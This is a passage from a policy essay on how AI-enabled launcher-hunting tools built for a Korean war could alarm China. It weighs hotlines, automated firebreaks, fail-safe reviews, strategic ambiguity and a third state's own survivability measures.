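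The builder gives up little by agreeing to a hotline, but a denial made over it may do little to reassure the third state. In an earlier example, a failure during a nearby war led an officer to put the chance that someone was attacking the warning system at about 50 per cent. If an innocent builder would always deny responsibility and a guilty one would do so nine times in ten, a denial lowers that estimate only to about 47 per cent. Suppose instead that the builder pulls its aircraft back 100 kilometres within the hour, which an innocent builder would always do and a guilty one would do only one time in five. The estimate then falls to about 17 per cent. The hotline is therefore most useful when the third state can use it to request an action that it can then observe.

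The other side also has to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Neither the United States nor China can speak for every state that builds military AI. If South Korean drones caused the alarm, the United States might need to ask South Korea before it could answer China.

If one of its drones went astray or its code spread to the wrong network, the builder could also use the line to tell the third state before that state found out. An early admission would be embarrassing, but more credible than an explanation offered after the third state had found the evidence.

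### Firebreaks and reviews

In Arms Control Today, Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions in advanced command systems from leading to nuclear escalation. The editorial does not describe a design. In a regional war, one version could stop targeting software from approving a strike on a listed nuclear site, or near a third state's border, until a senior officer had reviewed it.

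The builder could start without China's help by drawing up the list from its own intelligence. The delay would matter little for radars, headquarters and communication stations, which stay where they are, but it could defeat the purpose of the tool for mobile launchers. Iranian crews could set up and fire in as little as ten minutes at a prepared site, so a 20-minute review would often come too late. Commanders would probably ask to exempt launchers near the border, which the software would be most likely to confuse with Chinese ones.

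A firebreak is better at preventing an accident than at reassuring a suspicious neighbour like China, which could not see whether it was switched on. Arms Control Today also calls for regular reports by military officials on AI in nuclear operations, and for independent audits. Audits could give the builder's own government some assurance, but China would have little reason to trust auditors chosen in Washington or Seoul.

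A review before approval could catch the problem earlier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to hold independent, periodic "fail-safe" reviews of how AI could contribute to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. CNAS likewise recommends considering AI in reviews of the American arsenal. Both proposals focus on a state's own nuclear systems, but a government could use the same method to review conventional tools that might endanger another country's nuclear systems.

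The reviewers would ask whether the tool could reach a third state's forces, how easily the builder could redirect it, what the third state could see, and how many weapons that state could lose and still deter an attack. They would include specialists on China as well as North Korea, and would repeat the review after major updates. Many states already check whether new weapons comply with international law, so they have officials and procedures that these reviews could use.

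A review would take the builder some time and create a written record of risks it might prefer not to acknowledge. China could not check the findings unless the builder published them, and even then might not believe them. But a review can work without China's trust, because its first purpose is to make the builder notice what might provoke China. It might lead commanders to move a flight path or choose a different weapon.

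A review could also find that the threat to China was intentional. In 2018 the Pentagon planned to extend its launcher-hunting work to its other main adversaries, a group that usually included China and Russia, so it would have been hard to call the threat to China an unforeseen side effect. After such a finding, the state that built the tool could still try to limit the danger of escalation, but it could not honestly tell China that the tool was only for use against North Korea.

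### The case for ambiguity

Some of these measures would weaken deterrence against the intended target. If North Korea does not know how well the builder's software works, it has to assume that the builder might find most of its launchers. Suppose it has 20 launchers, and the builder would destroy either 18 or six of them, depending on how well the software works. A briefing that revealed the software's weaknesses would lead North Korea to expect 14 launchers to survive instead of two, and it might then take greater risks.

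American planners might also want China to doubt that its launchers would survive, because that doubt could make it more careful about entering a Korean war or lead it to spend money on tunnels instead of ships and aircraft. Perry World House adds that states want to keep their options open early in adopting a technology, before they know how useful it will be.

China relies on ambiguity too, because it wants any attacker to doubt that a first strike would succeed. If the United States offered information about its tools, it would probably ask for information in return, and Chinese officers might consider disclosing it more dangerous than the tools. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) argues that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the two countries' nuclear relationship. If so, Beijing might suspect that even a generous offer was an attempt to collect intelligence.

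The argument for ambiguity is strongest for details such as error rates and the disguises that fool the software, and much weaker for the weapons' reach. North Korea would gain little from a promise that drones would not enter China, but the promise might keep Chinese commanders from assuming that their own launchers were targets. Doubt about the drones' reach might also make China quicker to fire rather than more careful, since launching on warning is one way to protect launchers that an enemy may have found.

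### What a third state can do for itself

A third state can make its forces harder to find or destroy without waiting for assurances that it may never believe. This would protect it against every builder, including one that lies. Chen and Zhu, for example, suggested hardening silos.

The United States is considering similar steps. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, which argues for truck-mounted intercontinental missiles as insurance because AI, quantum computing, advanced sensing and autonomous systems might make submarines easier to find. Chinese researchers worry that AI could find truck-mounted missiles too.

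Decoys, deeper tunnels and back-up communication links are among the safer ways to protect a nuclear deterrent, because they make a disarming strike harder without requiring anyone to fire sooner. Building more missiles also helps, but it can prompt rivals to do the same. Pakistan, for example, has developed missiles that can carry several warheads, partly in response to Indian missile defences. Launch on warning and delegated launch authority are the most dangerous choices. Some analysts think India is moving towards launch on warning. Part of their evidence is that India now keeps some missiles in sealed canisters, which allow crews to attach the warheads in advance.

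Building tunnels and quieter submarines takes years, but a government can order launch on warning during a crisis if it already has the sensors. A state that neglects the safer measures in peacetime may therefore have only more dangerous ones, such as launch on warning, available when a neighbour's war begins.

China already has good reasons to protect its launchers from the United States, and the same decoys and tunnels would work against a converted Korean tool. This weakens the objection that China should not have to pay for protection against a tool another country built for a different war. The builder could help by accepting these precautions. For example, it could tell China before a Korean war that it expected Chinese launchers to disperse and would not treat dispersal alone as preparation for an attack.
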